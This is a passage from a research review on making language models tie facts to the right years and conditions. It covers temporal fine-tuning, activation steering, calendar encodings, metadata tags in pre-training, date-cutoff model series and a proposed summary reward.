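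Researchers have tried two main approaches. One adjusts a trained model to handle years better, and researchers have tested it on facts that change over time. The other tags each training document with information such as the website it came from. Tests of tagging mostly measure training speed and general benchmark scores, which don't show whether a model ties facts to the right dates or places.

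### Tuning a model to a chosen year

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) introduced "temporal alignment" in *Set the Clock*, which means getting a model to answer as of a chosen year. They built a set of 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The questions don't specify a date, so the model must answer without being told which year is meant. The answers from LLaMA 2 70B, an old open model, best matched the correct answers for 2019, even though its training data ran to September 2022.

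They tried three ways of making its answers more recent:

1. Prompting: add "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five examples whose answers were correct in 2022.
2. Fine-tuning to a year: train the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. The researchers favoured questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so that training would change which answer it preferred and not teach it new facts.
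3. Adaptive fine-tuning: find the latest year for which the model can produce the right answer to each training question, and train it to state that year before answering.

The F1 scores in the table measure the overlap between the model's words and the correct answer. The last column compares each reply with the answers for all 24 years and uses the closest match.

| LLaMA 2 70B | 2022 answers | 2021 answers | Closest year |
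|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the 2022 score by 62%, but a prompt that named the year did almost as well without any training. The last column hardly changed, which suggests the model mostly switched between answers it had already learned. Learning the question format doesn't explain the gain, because training on the same kind of questions with answers from random years didn't make the model's answers more up to date.

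This kind of fine-tuning changes the model's default scope, and the new default also goes out of date. The scores come from undated questions, so they don't show whether a model tuned to 2022 would still give the 2015 wage when asked about 2015. The tuning may not affect everything the model writes, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that it could change the year a model stated without changing the verb tenses to match.

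Adaptive fine-tuning comes closer to preserving a qualifier, because the model gives a year with its answer. A reader who sees that an answer is from 2019 knows to check for a newer one. But the scores measure only whether the answers were right, so we can't tell from them how often the stated years were correct.

Zhao and colleagues also tuned the model to earlier years. Tuning it to 2010 raised its score on the 2010 answers to as much as 2.8 times the original. The model was easiest to align to 2019, perhaps because people had not yet written much about the newest facts when the training data ended.

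### Shifting the model's internal state

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, moved a model towards a year without training it. Their method changes the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a question:

1. Run "2022" through the model and save its internal activity, h, at one or more of the early layers.
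2. Do the same for the word "recent".
3. Add the first and subtract the second, each multiplied by a fixed strength, while the model reads the question.

new activity = h(question) + 2 × h("2022") − h("recent")

When asked for the current prime minister of Japan, LLaMA 2 7B named Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. After its internal activity was shifted towards 2022, it named Fumio Kishida, who held the post that year.

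The researchers tested only the three sizes of LLaMA 2, on Zhao and colleagues' 9,000 test questions and on 1,000 of them that the smallest model answered relatively well. These are the F1 scores for the largest model:

| Method | 1,000 questions, 2021 | 1,000 questions, 2022 | 9,000 questions, 2021 | 9,000 questions, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated question | 23.9 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 13.0 |
| Year named in the prompt | 29.7 | 27.3 | 16.7 | 16.0 |
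| Fine-tuning | 32.9 | 29.4 | 19.3 | 17.7 |
| Shifted activity | 34.5 | 31.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 |

Govindan and colleagues report improvements of up to 44% over undated questions and 16% over prompts that name the year. Both figures match the first column, where 34.5 is 44% above 23.9 and 16% above 29.7. The table also includes a larger gain over undated questions, 53%, for the 2022 score on the same questions. The comparison with prompts that name the year is more useful, because anyone who knows which year they want can write it in the prompt. On the full set, the advantage over those prompts was about 3 points, and the scores remained low.

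The comparison with fine-tuning is less clear. The researchers lacked the resources to fully fine-tune the largest model, so they trained only a small set of added weights. When they fully fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model, it slightly outscored the shifted version on the 9,000 questions (14.0 against 13.6 for 2021, and 13.7 against 12.9 for 2022). The shift also has an advantage on the 1,000 questions, because its scores there come from whichever layers worked best.

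Fine-tuning a model to prefer a certain year may also make it less likely to abstain when it lacks that year's answer. On the 1,000 questions for 2022, the 13-billion-parameter model replied "I don't know" to 110 when they were undated, to 94 with its activity shifted, and to only 3 after fine-tuning. Govindan and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may have become overconfident, though they didn't investigate further.

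Making a shift takes about 0.05 seconds, so a system could in principle use a different one for each question. It would first have to identify the year the question was about.

### Putting years on a 60-year cycle

Undated questions test a model's default, but many questions do name a year. Han, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Ticktack*, tried to improve recall for such questions by changing how the model represents years. Text about the distant past is scarce, so a model sees few examples for any one ancient year. Ticktack groups years by the traditional East Asian calendar, in which the same 60 year names repeat in order. For years from AD 4 onwards:

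position = (year − 3) mod 60

"Mod 60" means the remainder after division by 60. Both 1965 and 2025 have position 42. Ticktack places each position at an angle on a circle (position 42 is at 6° × 42 = 252°) and distinguishes years that share a position by their distance from the centre. It adds this information to the model's representation of the text. Further training then makes representations of texts from the same position more alike, while continuing to train the model to predict text.

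The table compares the original models with versions that received either ordinary further training or Ticktack on the same data. TempLAMA has questions such as who owned a certain artwork in 2017, and is scored by F1. TempLS is a Chinese multiple-choice test by Han and colleagues that covers 75,000 BCE to 2025, and is scored by the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | TempLAMA: original | Ordinary training | Ticktack | TempLS: original | Ordinary training | Ticktack |
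|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.5 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 62.4 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.7 | 27.2 | 27.4 | 73.7 | 78.1 | 82.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 4.5 | 18.4 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 37.6 | 58.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 6.2 | 27.7 | 33.0 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 65.3 |

These tests measure whether a model gives the right answer for a stated year, but ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement on TempLAMA. Ticktack's biggest advantage is for LLaMA 2 on TempLS, where two of the scores without it are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Those models may have struggled with the Chinese text or the answer format, and part of the gain may come from overcoming that.

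The calendar itself may contribute little. When Han and colleagues added the 60-year encoding but left out the objective that groups similar texts, three of the four models did worse on TempLS than with ordinary training. They don't report testing the grouping objective with ordinary years. There is also no obvious reason for years 60 apart to have similar representations, since a fact that is true in 2025 is far more likely to have been true in 2024 than in 1965.

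### Tagging each training document

Tuning a finished model can't recover dates that were missing when it first read the text. Metadata conditioning supplies such information from the start by putting a tag before each training document. Ordinary training reduces this loss over the pieces of text x₁, x₂ and so on:

loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With a tag M, the loss becomes:

loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | M, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

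The sum still covers only the document, so the model uses the tag but doesn't have to predict it. If the tag is "California, 2015" and the document says "The minimum wage is $9.00", only one rate fits the tag. Without the tag, the model has to divide its probability among the rates for every state and year it has read about. A tag for the source could similarly separate an official drug label from an article about off-label uses.

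Most of the research, however, uses other tags. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tagged text with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. (They mention that Dhingra and colleagues had used timestamps in 2022 to train time-aware models.) Their method, MeCo, tags the text for the first 90% of training and omits the tags for the rest, so that the model also learns to work without them. A model trained only on tagged text did much worse on prompts with no tag.

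A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten general tests after training on 160 billion tokens (pieces of text). An ordinary model scored 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo, so MeCo reached the same score with 33% less training data. The tests cover areas such as science and common sense, and don't measure whether the model retains qualifiers.

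Replacing each website's name with a random code worked just as well. Marking which documents came from the same website was apparently enough to speed up training. But to answer a question about 2015, the model has to connect the year in the question with the year in the tag, which it couldn't do if the tag were a random code.

Tags can also affect a model's answers after training. On a test of common sense, a MeCo model scored 60.9% when the address of a trivia site came before the question, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A date tag might steer a model towards the facts of that time, but this experiment didn't test date tags.

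### Which tags help

Later studies disagree on how widely the benefit extends. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (*URLs Help, Topics Guide*, 2025) found that only web addresses sped up training. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. The advantage appeared when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8% against 46.7% on average) but almost disappeared without them (46.9% against 46.7%). The researchers could not reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software.

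Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then found that other tags could help if they were detailed enough. These are average scores on nine general tests:

| Tag before the document | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |

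If dates work the same way, an exact date would be a better tag than a decade. But neither study tagged documents with dates or countries, and the differences in general knowledge are about one percentage point at most.

*Beyond URLs* also tried putting the tag after the document, so that the model had to predict it. Free-form descriptions of topic and format helped there too. Predicting dates in the same way would train a model to work out when a text was written, which is useful when a search returns an undated page. Many training documents have no reliable date, but software could estimate some of the missing dates. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) combines several search models, each specialized in a different period, and finds that together they predict a document's date better than a single general model does.

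### Why short prompts may not benefit

Tagging may even make a model worse at inferring a scope that the user hasn't stated. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using strings of symbols generated from artificial grammars. For each string, they chose between two sets of rules five times, which gave 32 possible grammars. During training, half the strings came with tags that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. They then gave each model the start of a new, untagged string and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically. The table gives the success rates in percent.

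| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| All five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

Models trained with detailed tags failed almost completely on the shortest prompts. With longer prompts they recovered, and those trained with one or three tags did somewhat better than the model trained without any. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the missing tag, then:

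P(y | x) = Σⱼ P(j | x) × P(y | x, j)

The model has to learn how likely each tag is given the prompt, and what to predict once the tag is known. Tags make the second easier to learn, but the model gets less practice at the first because the tag is often supplied.

Suppose someone asks for "California's minimum wage", and the model considers 2015 30% likely and 2016 70% likely. Even if it knows both rates, it gives $10.00, the 2016 rate, a probability of 70%, whichever year the person meant. Learning the rates better wouldn't help it identify the year. If the question names the year, the model can identify it easily, and a short question shouldn't reduce accuracy. This is an extrapolation from a small model of artificial grammars, which contains no facts about the world.

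### Tags in a large model

Developers have begun to use tags in much larger models. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Its tags include content type, language, subject area and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict the tag as well as the document. After that, the tag remained in the input but no longer counted towards the loss, so that training could focus on the text.

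StepFun doesn't list dates or countries among the tags. It also doesn't compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without tags, so the model's benchmark scores can't show how much the tags helped. StepFun says the model can be inconsistent about time in specialized subjects and long conversations.

### A separate model for each year

Developers can also train a model only on text written up to a chosen date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists two such series of small models. ChronoGPT-Instruct has 26 models, whose training text ends in successive years from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT-Instruct has 12, covering 2013 to 2024. Economists want such models for testing forecasts on past events, because an ordinary model's training text may include the outcomes.

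*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tests the ChronoGPT models' dated knowledge directly by asking each one to name the US president in different years. The paper acknowledges that scanned documents with the wrong date can still let later information into the training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares its models with others of similar size on general benchmarks, which do not test dated knowledge.

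A training cutoff excludes later facts but doesn't sort the earlier ones by date. A model trained on text up to 2015 has read about many years of minimum wages, and it could give the 2013 rate when asked for the 2015 rate. Faro and colleagues' 2025 system, described in *Beyond URLs*, trains parts of a model on text from different periods and uses the question's date to choose among them. The date can then affect the answer, but only if the question includes one.

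### Rewarding summaries that keep their conditions

None of these methods trains a model to keep the limits of a finding when it writes a summary. Reinforcement learning could do this with a reward based on the source:

reward = conditions kept in the summary / conditions stated in the source

Llama 3.3's summary of the dulaglutide trial kept only one of the abstract's five conditions, the patients, so it would score 1/5. A summary that added the dose and duration would score 3/5.

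On its own, this reward would favour summaries that copy every detail, so it would need a limit on length and more weight for the conditions that matter most to the reader. It should also penalize invented conditions, as ConditionalQA's F1 score does.

The harder problem is finding a reliable judge, because judging models differ widely in how many claims they flag for covering a broader population than the source does. If one of them provided the reward, training would also teach the model to repeat the errors that judge missed. People would need to check a sample of the summaries against their sources, including those with the highest rewards.
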